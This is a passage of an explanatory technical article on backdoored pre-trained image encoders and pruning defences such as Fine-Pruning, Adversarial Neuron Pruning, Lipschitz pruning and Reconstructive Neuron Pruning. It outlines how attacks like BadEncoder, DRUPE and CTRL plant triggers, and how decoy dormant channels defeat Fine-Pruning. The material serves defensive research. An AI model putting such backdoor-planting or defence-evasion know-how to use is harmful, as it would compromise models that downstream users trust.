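# Finding clean channels in a backdoored pre-trained encoder by unlearning and recovery

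## Backdoors, encoders and channels

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. Pre-trained encoders are attractive targets because most people lack the images and computing power to train a good one, so they download one from a public repository. They then train only a classification head, a few layers that turn the features into a label for their own task.

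The head can inherit the encoder's backdoor even if the user trains it only on clean pictures. Feng, Tao and colleagues illustrate this with ships and trucks in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. The attacker alters the encoder so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same features as a picture of a truck. The user then trains a head that correctly links those features to trucks, so it labels a ship with the trigger as a truck but still recognises ships without it. Feng and colleagues also measured the average similarity between the features of 1,024 random pictures, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Adding the trigger raised it from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

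A user would see almost nothing wrong with a backdoored encoder. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted a backdoor in an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a head for STL-10, another ten-class photograph set. The head classified 76.18% of clean test pictures correctly, against 76.14% with the untouched encoder. When the test pictures had a white square in the corner, it classified 99.73% of them as trucks. The attack copies the features of a reference photograph of a truck, and its success depends on which photograph is used. With two other photographs, the success rates were 11.64% and 0.23%. Jia and colleagues found that the attack works once the head classifies at least one of the attacker's reference pictures correctly.

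### Two rates

Nearly every result in this field is a pair of numbers, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class when the trigger is added.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pictures, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is "truck". The model labels 760 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 76%. Someone then pastes the trigger onto the 900 pictures that show no truck, and the model labels 891 of them "truck". The attack success rate is 891/900, or 99%.

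A model with no backdoor also mistakes some pictures for trucks. If it does so for 27 of the 900, its attack success rate is 3%. This baseline depends on which pictures are counted. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leaves out pictures that already belong to the attacker's class, as in the example. Jia and colleagues put the trigger on all test pictures, including real trucks. Their method would count the clean model's 27 mistakes plus the trucks it correctly recognises, perhaps 76, for a total of 103 in 1,000, or 10.3%. They measured 10.38% for STL-10 with a clean encoder. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the baseline was 37.53% because the target digit was the most common class.

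Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy is very informative alone. For example, a network so damaged that it labels every input "cat" can have an attack success rate of zero but a clean accuracy of only 10%.

### What a channel is

Most of the encoders in these experiments are ResNet-18s, which are standard convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input and produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. A channel is one feature map together with the filter that produces it. In some papers, "filter" or "neuron" means the same thing.

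Pruning a channel means setting its filter's weights to zero. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) write this as multiplication by a mask whose entries are 0 for pruned channels and 1 for the rest. Later methods let each entry take any value between 0 and 1, so a channel can be weakened without being removed.

A normalisation layer usually follows the convolution. In batch normalisation, the usual kind in these networks, it takes a channel's output $z$, subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $s$, and then applies two learned numbers, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

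$$z' = \gamma \, \frac{z-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, these scales and shifts typically make up less than 1% of an encoder's parameters, but changing them can greatly change what the network does, even if the filters stay the same. For example, if $\gamma$ is zero, the channel outputs $\beta$ whatever the picture shows, and its filter has no further effect.

### Three ways in

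A user who combines a downloaded encoder with collected pictures has two things to worry about, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues distinguish three threats.

In the first case, the encoder is poisoned and the user's dataset is clean. The provider may be dishonest, or a third party may have taken a clean encoder, planted a backdoor and uploaded it again. An attacker may also have slipped poisoned images into an honest provider's pre-training data.

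In the second threat, the encoder is clean and the attacker poisons the user's labelled dataset, which requires no knowledge of the encoder. When a fifth of the target class's images were poisoned, a simple patch attack reached a success rate of 92.21% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 85.04%.

In the third scenario, both the encoder and the dataset carry the same trigger, which could happen if the user gets both from one supplier. This is the hardest case to clean up because purifying only the encoder or only the dataset may leave the backdoor working through the other. Poisoning the dataset also strengthens weak encoder attacks such as SSLBackdoor, whose success rate rose from 36.48% with a clean dataset to at least 87% with a poisoned one.

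Two independent attackers can also act at the same time, with different triggers and target classes. The defender does not know which of these situations applies and cannot assume that the available images are suitable for checking the encoder.

### The attacks by name

Five encoder attacks recur in the results, and two of them, BadEncoder and DRUPE, alter a finished encoder. BadEncoder pulls the features of triggered pictures towards those of a reference picture. Tao, Wang and colleagues introduced DRUPE in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. It does the same as BadEncoder but keeps the triggered pictures' features among those of ordinary pictures, where detectors tend to miss them.

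The other three attacks only poison the pre-training data. They exploit contrastive learning, which trains the encoder without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops. SSLBackdoor (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021, *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*) pastes a visible patch onto pictures of the target class. CTRL (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022, *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*) hides its trigger in the picture's frequencies, where the eye does not notice it. CorruptEncoder (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*) places the trigger beside an object of the target class and needs only about three reference pictures.

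These attacks differ greatly in strength, which matters when judging a defence against them. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' tests with a clean user dataset, BadEncoder succeeded on 97.56% to 99.63% of triggered pictures and DRUPE on 80.49% to 98.10%, depending on the datasets. CorruptEncoder reached 58.46%. CTRL reached 44.90% on CIFAR-10 but only 9.88% on STL-10, where the model's clean accuracy was about 52%. If its errors were evenly spread, a model that inaccurate would assign about 5% of other pictures to any given class by mistake, so there was little backdoor to remove on STL-10.

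An attack's recipe doesn't fully determine its strength either. Li and colleagues themselves got between 61.9% and 85.3% with CTRL on CIFAR-10, depending on which contrastive algorithm trained the encoder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured 96.2% for CorruptEncoder and 5.5% for SSLBackdoor on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. CorruptEncoder also scored higher in the later tests on ten classes, but by a much smaller margin.

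Newer attacks have appeared since. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) optimises an imperceptible trigger to differ from the augmentations that contrastive training applies to every image. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports success rates 1.2% to 45.9% higher than those of earlier poisoning attacks on 100 ImageNet classes. DRUPE remains hard to detect. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), an existing detector was 4% accurate on five classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, and the paper's improved version was 60% accurate.

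### Trigger-activated change

If one had the trigger, there would be an obvious way to see which channels react to it: run the same pictures through the network with and without it, and compare. Zheng and colleagues called the result trigger-activated change. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ it is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \right\rVert_2$$

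$D$ is a set of test pictures, $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's feature map for picture $x$, and $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the same picture with the trigger added. The double bars mean the ordinary length of a vector. If a channel's map has four values, and the trigger raises one by 3 and another by 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the change for that picture is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The channel's score is the average of this change over the pictures in $D$.

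*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that keeps the sign of the difference. A channel that the trigger pushes up on half the pictures and down on the other half gets a large score from the first formula but a score near zero from this one.

The score measures a channel's involvement directly, without assuming what backdoor channels look like. But computing it requires the trigger, which a defender does not have, so every practical method ranks channels by some substitute. Some methods use the size of the weights, while others deliberately damage the network's accuracy and see which channels help restore it. Iwahana and colleagues estimate the change in the encoder's final features by finding the smallest shift that would push every clean picture into a given class.

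### Three claims about where a backdoor sits

A backdoor is localised if it depends on a small, identifiable set of components. This can mean that a few channels respond to the trigger, that removing a few channels stops the backdoor, or that a defender without the trigger can find those channels. These claims are often confused, but the first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

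Researchers who plant their own backdoors can use trigger-activated change to measure whether the response to the trigger is concentrated in a few channels. Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier on labelled pictures poisoned with a patch, and found that a few channels in some layers had extremely high scores. In encoders, the concentration seems to vary with the attack. Tao and colleagues found that a few of the 512 features from a BadEncoder encoder had values above 1.0 on triggered pictures, while almost all stayed below 1.0 on clean pictures. The DRUPE attack was designed to remove this kind of abnormality, and it succeeds about as often as earlier attacks. An attacker can therefore avoid a conspicuous response in the final features, but channels in earlier layers may behave differently.

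Pruning the channels that respond most strongly to the trigger may not remove the backdoor. Later layers may make little use of a channel that responds strongly, in which case pruning it has little effect. The network may also transmit the trigger signal through several paths, each sufficient to activate the backdoor, so that the backdoor survives the loss of the most responsive channels. Testing whether removal works requires pruning the channels and measuring both rates again.

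Li and colleagues argue that contrastive training entangles triggered pictures with pictures of the target class in the feature space, whereas an attack on ordinary supervised training ties the trigger to a label and need not align the features. If the encoder uses the same channels for the trigger and the target class, such as trucks, removing those channels also makes it worse at recognising that class. Iwahana and colleagues tried both pruning and retraining with their estimate of the trigger's effect, and retraining worked better. This is some evidence that pruning is not the best use of such knowledge, though it does not show that pruning must fail.

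The claim that matters most to a defender is that the right channels can be found without the trigger, and it has the weakest support. Iwahana and colleagues report that existing substitutes for trigger-activated change often agree poorly with it. They tested five defences that pick out suspect neurons, using CIFAR-10 classifiers under six attacks. The average attack success rate was 99.71% without a defence and between 19.57% and 62.65% with one, depending on the defence. These were supervised classifiers, arguably the easier case. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared a weight-based substitute with the true scores and found a positive correlation in a supervised classifier, but no dependable one in a DRUPE encoder. They conclude that the encoder's backdoor relies on more dispersed channels. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the substitute would also fail if the response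 were concentrated in a few channels with unremarkable weights.

The same ambiguity arises whenever a pruning defence fails. The defender may have picked the wrong channels, or there may have been no small set worth picking. Someone who has the trigger can distinguish these cases by pruning channels in order of their true trigger-activated change and measuring how soon the attack success rate falls and how much clean accuracy is lost.

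## Three earlier ways of choosing channels to prune

A defender who lacks the trigger cannot rank channels by trigger-activated change, so they have to guess what distinguishes a backdoor channel. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried three guesses: the channel activates weakly on clean inputs, it is unusually sensitive to perturbation, or its weights are unusually large. Each guess led to a pruning rule that did well in its inventors' tests. Most of those tests used classifiers that had learned the backdoor from labelled, poisoned data, so it was unclear whether the rules would work on encoders.

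### Fine-Pruning

The oldest rule, from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), is to prune channels that are idle on clean inputs. A backdoored network does its ordinary task about as well as a clean one, so it must have had spare capacity to learn the backdoor, and the idle channels are a likely place for it. *BadNets*, which described an early attack that puts a small pattern (the trigger) on some training images and changes their labels, had already found that triggered inputs activate channels that are dormant on clean ones. *Fine-Pruning* found the same in networks that recognise faces and spoken digits.

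"Dormant" has an exact meaning here. These networks pass each channel's output through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone, and a dormant channel outputs zero. Fine-Pruning scores channel $k$ by its average output over a set $D$ of clean inputs:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{mean}\big(F_k(x)\big)$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the channel's feature map after ReLU. The defender prunes the channel with the lowest score, measures clean accuracy, and repeats with the next lowest until accuracy drops below a preset limit. This requires a clean, labelled validation set but no training. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing a channel affects the output more. Iwahana and colleagues also work at the end of the network, because the trigger's effects in earlier layers accumulate there.

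Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first channels to go responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. Then came channels that responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning reached channels that the ordinary task needed. When Liu and colleagues stopped at an accuracy loss of about 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (The traffic-sign attack counted any wrong label as a success, which makes it harder to defend against.)

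This is only weak evidence of localisation. The backdoor was separable from the ordinary task, but the attack success rate dropped sharply only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels.

Liu and colleagues also showed how an attacker can get around the rule. The attacker first trains a clean network and prunes its dormant channels, then trains the smaller network on poisoned data so that the backdoor must share channels with the ordinary task. Finally, the attacker puts the pruned channels back as decoys, lowering their biases (constants added to each channel's output before ReLU) to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes dormant channels now removes the decoys first. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. For spoken digits, lowering the attack success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared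 with 4% without this workaround.

So backdoor channels need not be quiet. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can also suppress channels that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a channel fires rather than whether it fires.

Their remedy was to fine-tune the network on clean data after pruning, which gives the method its name. Fine-tuning alone often fails because gradient descent changes a channel's weights only if some input activates the channel, and clean inputs leave the backdoor channels dormant. Pruning removes those dormant channels. If the attacker has instead moved the backdoor into channels that clean inputs also activate, fine-tuning can change them. On the ordinary spoken-digit attack, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 43.5%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left 2%. Against the attack with decoys, the combination left 0%. Much of this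 success comes from retraining, so it is weaker evidence that the defender pruned the right channels.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, also assumed that backdoor channels are dormant on clean pictures, but asked how easily a small change to the weights would activate them. They multiplied each channel's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, with both $\delta$ and $\xi$ kept between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

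Suppose a channel's weighted input on a clean picture is 2 and its bias is −2.5. The sum is −0.5, so ReLU outputs 0. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the weights can grow by 40% and the bias can shrink by 40%, which gives $2.8 - 1.5 = 1.3$. The channel is now active even though the picture contains no trigger.

Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor, and one had a backdoor whose trigger differs from picture to picture. They searched for the perturbations that most increased the loss on clean pictures. For the same $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and they put most of the misclassified pictures in the attacker's class. This suggested pruning the most sensitive channels.

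To find them, the method learns a mask $m$ with one value per channel:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the loss on clean data, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel's parameters by that channel's number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second is the loss under the worst perturbation allowed, and the mask can reduce it by scaling down channels that make the network sensitive to perturbations. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the second term counts four times as much as the first.

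The algorithm starts with every mask value at 1. For each batch of pictures, it draws random perturbations, moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss, and then moves the mask one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective. After 2,000 batches, the defender prunes the channels whose mask value is below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength. In networks with batch normalisation, the method perturbs and masks the normalisation's scale and shift instead of the channel's weights and bias, because the normalisation would cancel out scaling the weights and bias by the same factor.

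The method needs only a little clean labelled data. Wu and Wang used 500 pictures, 1% of CIFAR-10's training set. They say this is enough because there are few values to learn. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 channels. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points, without any fine-tuning.

In another of their experiments, on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, pruning two channels in the second layer reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer instead left the attack success rate at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%. This is a very clear case of a localised backdoor, though in a very small network.

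Wu and Wang also learned a mask for ResNet-18 without the perturbation term. No mask value came close to zero. Pruning about 5% of the channels, starting with the lowest-ranked, still disabled the backdoor, but pruning further reduced clean accuracy much more than it did with the full method. So the perturbations help separate backdoor channels from useful ones.

But sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a backdoor. Wu and Wang varied the number of steps the algorithm takes to find the worst perturbation, using the Blend attack, which overlays a trigger on the picture. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, taking one step pruned 233 channels and left an attack success rate of 0.46%, while taking ten pruned 296 channels and left a rate of 31.34%. The extra steps made the defence worse, apparently because strong perturbations make so many channels sensitive that the backdoor channels no longer stand out. With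 $\epsilon = 0.1$, the extra steps helped, reducing the rate from 65.19% to 0.90%. Clean networks also have sensitive channels, though less sensitive ones, so a low mask value does not by itself show that a channel belongs to a backdoor.

### Channel Lipschitzness Pruning

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced trigger-activated change, wanted a substitute they could compute from the weights alone. They reasoned that since a small trigger causes a large change in the output, the channels responsible must be capable of large changes, and that this should be visible in those channels' weights.

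The relevant quantity is the Lipschitz constant. For a function $g$, it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. If $L$ is 3, moving the input by a distance of 1 can move the output by at most 3. The exact constant for a channel deep inside a network is hard to compute, but there is a simple upper bound:

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}} \le \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

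$W_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, and $W^{(i)}$ holds all the weights of an earlier layer $i$. The spectral norm $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so comparing those channels requires only $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$.

To compute this score, Zheng and colleagues reshape each filter into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter's grid. The result only approximates the spectral norm of the full convolution, but it takes much less computation. They treat the convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one step by multiplying the channel's weights by the ratio of the normalisation's scale to its standard deviation. A filter with modest weights can therefore get a high score if the normalisation amplifies it.

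The rule prunes every channel whose score exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations:

$$\text{cut-off}^{(l)} = \bar\sigma^{(l)} + u\,d^{(l)}$$

Here $\bar\sigma^{(l)}$ is the mean score in layer $l$ and $d^{(l)}$ is the standard deviation, computed by dividing by the number of channels.

In a made-up layer, five channels score 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. The mean is 1.0. The squared deviations are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. With $u = 1.5$ the cut-off is $1.0 + 1.5 \times 0.4 = 1.6$, and the rule prunes only the last channel. With $u = 0$ the cut-off is the mean, and the rule also prunes the channel that scores 1.1. With $u = 3$ the cut-off is 2.2, and the rule prunes nothing. No value in a set of five can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the rule can prune a channel only if $u$ is below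 2. Real layers have dozens or hundreds of channels, so $u$ can be larger. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs.

Whatever the distribution of scores, at most one in ten can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean (Cantelli's inequality). With $u = 3$, the rule can therefore never remove more than a tenth of a layer's channels. Using the rule therefore means assuming that the backdoor depends on a few conspicuous channels.

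The assumption held up well for the classifiers that Zheng and colleagues tested. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89%. The procedure used no data and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. As the researchers lowered $u$, the attack success rate dropped to near zero well before clean accuracy started to fall, as expected if backdoor channels had the highest scores.

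The method needs no data, but $u$ can be hard to choose. Values between 3 and 4 worked for most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was about 9. A defender with no clean pictures cannot measure how much a given cut-off reduces accuracy.

### How the rules compare on classifiers

Zheng and colleagues ran all three methods on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, giving 500 clean pictures to the two that need data. The average attack success rate after pruning was 39.29% for Fine-Pruning, 18.23% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 2.81% for Lipschitz pruning. The average for Adversarial Neuron Pruning is raised by one attack, which shifts every class to the next one and still succeeded 86.22% of the time. The other six attacks averaged about 7%. Three of the seven results for Adversarial Neuron Pruning are identical, to two decimal places, to those of another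 defence in the same table. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison deserves some caution.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. Performance varied considerably with the setting, and most newer methods were not substantially better than two seminal ones. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), Adversarial Neuron Pruning did relatively well regardless of how much of the training data was poisoned, except against a few attacks.

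*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an unlearn-and-recover method that beat the older Adversarial Neuron Pruning on 9 of 12 CIFAR-10 attacks. The paper also reports that Adversarial Neuron Pruning fails on attacks that optimise the backdoor in the network's feature space. These failures may matter for encoders, because BadEncoder and DRUPE both work on the features.

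### Lipschitz pruning on poisoned encoders

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang and colleagues tested Lipschitz pruning on downloaded encoders. They assumed a user who has no pictures that are certain to be clean, and Lipschitz pruning was the only removal method they knew of that needs no clean data.

They gave the method a considerable advantage by assuming that the defender knows where the backdoor is. When only the encoder carried a backdoor, from BadEncoder or DRUPE, they pruned only the encoder. When only the user's dataset was poisoned, they pruned the linear layers of the classification head, although the original method covers only convolutions. When the encoder and the dataset carried the same trigger, they pruned both the encoder and the head. In each case they tried every value of $u$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and used the trigger to measure the attack success rate at each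 one, whereas a real defender would have to pick a single value without seeing those rates.

No value of $u$ gave both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy in any of the three situations. The two rates fell almost together as $u$ decreased, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found values that removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy. A badly chosen cut-off is unlikely to explain the failure, since the search covered values well beyond the usual ones.

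The likely reason is that, as noted earlier, the weight-based score tracked trigger-activated change in a supervised classifier but not in a DRUPE encoder. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained end to end on BadNets data, and the comparison covered the last four convolutional layers of each network.

A signature learned from one way of planting a backdoor may not carry over to another. A classifier trained from scratch on poisoned labels learns the trigger and the ordinary task at the same time, and large weights may be an easy way to let a small patch determine the output. DRUPE alters an encoder that is already trained, which does not obviously require large weights. This explanation is a guess, because the two networks differ in training objective, starting point and attack, and comparing them cannot show which difference broke the correlation.

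The missing correlation also does not rule out a backdoor concentrated in a few of the encoder's channels, since those channels could have unremarkable weights. The pruning curves are ambiguous for the same reason. If ten of a layer's 512 channels carried the backdoor and the weight-based scores were unrelated to which ten, pruning the 51 highest-scoring channels would remove one of the ten on average, and pruning half the layer would remove five. Pruning enough channels to remove most of the ten would also remove most of the channels that the ordinary task relies on, so both rates would fall together, much as they would if the backdoor were spread across the whole layer.

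## Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

The three earlier rules each select channels by a property that backdoor channels are supposed to have. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, published in 2023 by Li and colleagues (not the group that designed the CTRL attack), identifies suspect channels indirectly. The defender deliberately ruins the network's ordinary accuracy, restores as much of it as possible by turning channels down, and then prunes the channels that were turned down most.

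### The algorithm

The defender starts with a backdoored classifier and a small set $D$ of clean, labelled pictures. Li and colleagues used about 500 pictures for CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set. No step uses the trigger.

The algorithm begins with clean unlearning. Ordinary training lowers the loss by moving every weight a little way against the gradient. Unlearning moves every weight the other way, which is called gradient ascent:

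$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\,w),\,y\big)$$

Here $f(x;w)$ is the network's output for picture $x$ when its weights are $w$, and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This probability can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss has no upper limit and the ascent never stops on its own. The defender stops it when accuracy on $D$ is close to chance. The code that Li and colleagues released stops the ascent at 20% accuracy, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

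Next comes recovery. The defender freezes the damaged weights $\hat w$, gives each channel a mask value that starts at 1, and lowers the loss on the same pictures by changing only the mask:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat w),\,y\big)$$

After every update, the code resets any mask value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. In practice the mask multiplies only the scale $\gamma$ in the batch normalisation after each convolution, so the output of channel $k$ becomes

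$$z'_k = m_k\,\gamma_k\,\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{s_k} + \beta_k$$

A ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these scales. (Wu and Wang's count of 4,810 presumably includes the ten outputs of the final layer.)

The defender then discards the damaged network, goes back to the original one, and sets the scale $\gamma_k$ to zero for every channel whose mask value is at or below a cut-off. All other weights keep their original values, and the defender does no fine-tuning afterwards.

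The method takes little computation. The code page, *Code for ICML 2023 Paper "Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense"*, includes the log of a run on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Unlearning ruined the classifier in 52 weight updates (13 passes through the 500 pictures, with four batches per pass), and recovery took 80 updates of the mask.

### What a low mask value means

The gradient for a single mask value shows what recovery measures. Differentiating the loss with respect to $m_k$ gives

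$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k} = \gamma_k \sum \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'_k}\cdot\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

where the sum runs over the pictures in a batch and the positions in the feature map. If the gradient is positive, letting more of the channel's signal through would make clean pictures harder to classify, so the update lowers the mask value. If it is negative, the channel is helping. But the mask value starts at its maximum of 1, so a channel that always helps just stays there. Recovery can therefore repair the network only by weakening channels that do harm, and a low mask value means that a channel did harm in the damaged network.

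The idea behind the method is that unlearning on clean pictures destroys the ordinary task but leaves the backdoor in place, which exposes the channels that serve the backdoor. Wu and Wang's perturbations sent most misclassified pictures to the attacker's class, which suggests a further reason why the method would find these channels. The backdoor already gives the network a way to produce a wrong answer, so gradient ascent may well raise the loss by using it on clean pictures. Recovery would then have to stop the backdoor from affecting those pictures.

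On this reading, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning closely resembles Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and its released code builds on Wu and Wang's. Both methods raise the loss on clean images and then learn a mask that lowers it, but Reconstructive Neuron Pruning damages the network only once and does not limit how far any weight can move.

The log gives some support to the idea that the backdoor survives unlearning. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.8% on the 500 pictures and from 93.4% to 33.7% on the test pictures, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. But the attack success rate could stay high even if the network no longer responded to the trigger, because a damaged network that puts most clean pictures in the attacker's class will also put most triggered pictures there. Li and colleagues found that the unlearned network helps to identify the attacker's class and reconstruct the trigger,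 which is easier to explain if the damage exposes the backdoor.

Recovery does not remove the backdoor from the damaged network. In the log, the mask brought clean accuracy back to 84.0%. The attack success rate fell to 47.9% after seven passes, then rose again, ending at 69.9%. The recovery objective does not include the trigger, so a mask value only has to fall far enough to stop a channel from hurting accuracy on clean pictures. A channel weakened by half may still pass on a strong trigger signal. The attack stops working only once the defender completely switches off the suspect channels in the original network.

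A low mask value also doesn't prove that a channel belongs to the backdoor. Twelve channels in this run ended with a mask value of exactly 0, the lowest possible. Pruning all twelve from the original network left the attack success rate at 99.9% and clean accuracy at 93.5%, so as a group they mattered little to either task. Unlearning presumably changed their weights in a way that made them harmful. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival account that identifies backdoor channels by how much unlearning changes their weights, with no need for recovery.

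### Why the two steps differ in granularity

Unlearning changes each weight separately, but recovery adjusts only one number per channel. Li and colleagues call these the neuron level and the filter level, which can be confusing because the pruned "neurons" they count are channels. They tried all four combinations, and unlearning weights and then recovering channels worked best.

If the defender updates individual weights in both steps, recovery is ordinary training on clean pictures, starting from a damaged network. It can undo the ascent by moving the weights back or to some other setting that classifies the 500 pictures correctly. This repairs the network but doesn't show which channels to remove, and training on clean pictures does little to remove the backdoor.

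If unlearning and recovery both use channel masks, unlearning does the wrong kind of damage. A mask can only turn channels down, and the quickest way to ruin clean accuracy is to turn down the channels that the ordinary task needs most. Recovery then turns those channels back up. The mask values of the backdoor channels may stay near 1 throughout, because these channels contribute little to clean accuracy and removing them would not have raised the loss. A channel can end with a low value for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

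The remaining alternative is to unlearn with a channel mask and recover by adjusting the weights. This has both problems because unlearning damages useful channels and recovery can compensate for the damage anywhere in the network.

In the asymmetric version, unlearning can alter any weight, but recovery can only scale channels. Unlearning can therefore turn a useful channel harmful, which a mask between 0 and 1 can't do. Recovery can't reverse that change, so it has to turn the channel down. The mask is informative because recovery is too limited to restore the original network. These explanations follow from how the two steps work. The comparison shows only that the asymmetric version performed best, and a different combination might still work with other stopping rules or learning rates.

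### Results on twelve attacks

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers with twelve kinds of backdoor. Besides BadNets and Blend, these included Trojan, which adds a pattern to the picture; SIG, which overlays a faint wave; WaNet, which slightly warps the picture; and Dynamic, whose trigger differs from picture to picture. They also included attacks designed with defences in mind, such as DFST, which hides the trigger in the network's feature space, and A-Blend, which aims to stop triggered pictures from standing apart from clean ones in that space.

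The average attack success rate fell from 96.34% to 5.03%, the best result among the five defences compared, including Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to a reported 92.18%, although the twelve individual results average about 92.4%. The drop was therefore between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points, about the same as for Adversarial Neuron Pruning in Wu and Wang's own tests.

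Li and colleagues also tested the method on the BadNets backdoor with one step removed at a time. When they skipped unlearning and learned the mask on the original network, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. This makes sense because the original network already classifies the clean pictures well, so the mask has hardly any loss to reduce. When they kept unlearning but pruned without recovery, clean accuracy was 40.5%. Both steps are therefore necessary in this version of the method.

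The 100% attack success rate without unlearning could mean that the method ranked the channels badly, or that it pruned hardly any of them. The mask that Wu and Wang learned without perturbations had no values near zero either, yet pruning its lowest-ranked channels still disabled the backdoor. A mask learned on an undamaged network may therefore rank channels somewhat usefully even when few of them fall below a fixed cut-off.

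### How few channels it takes

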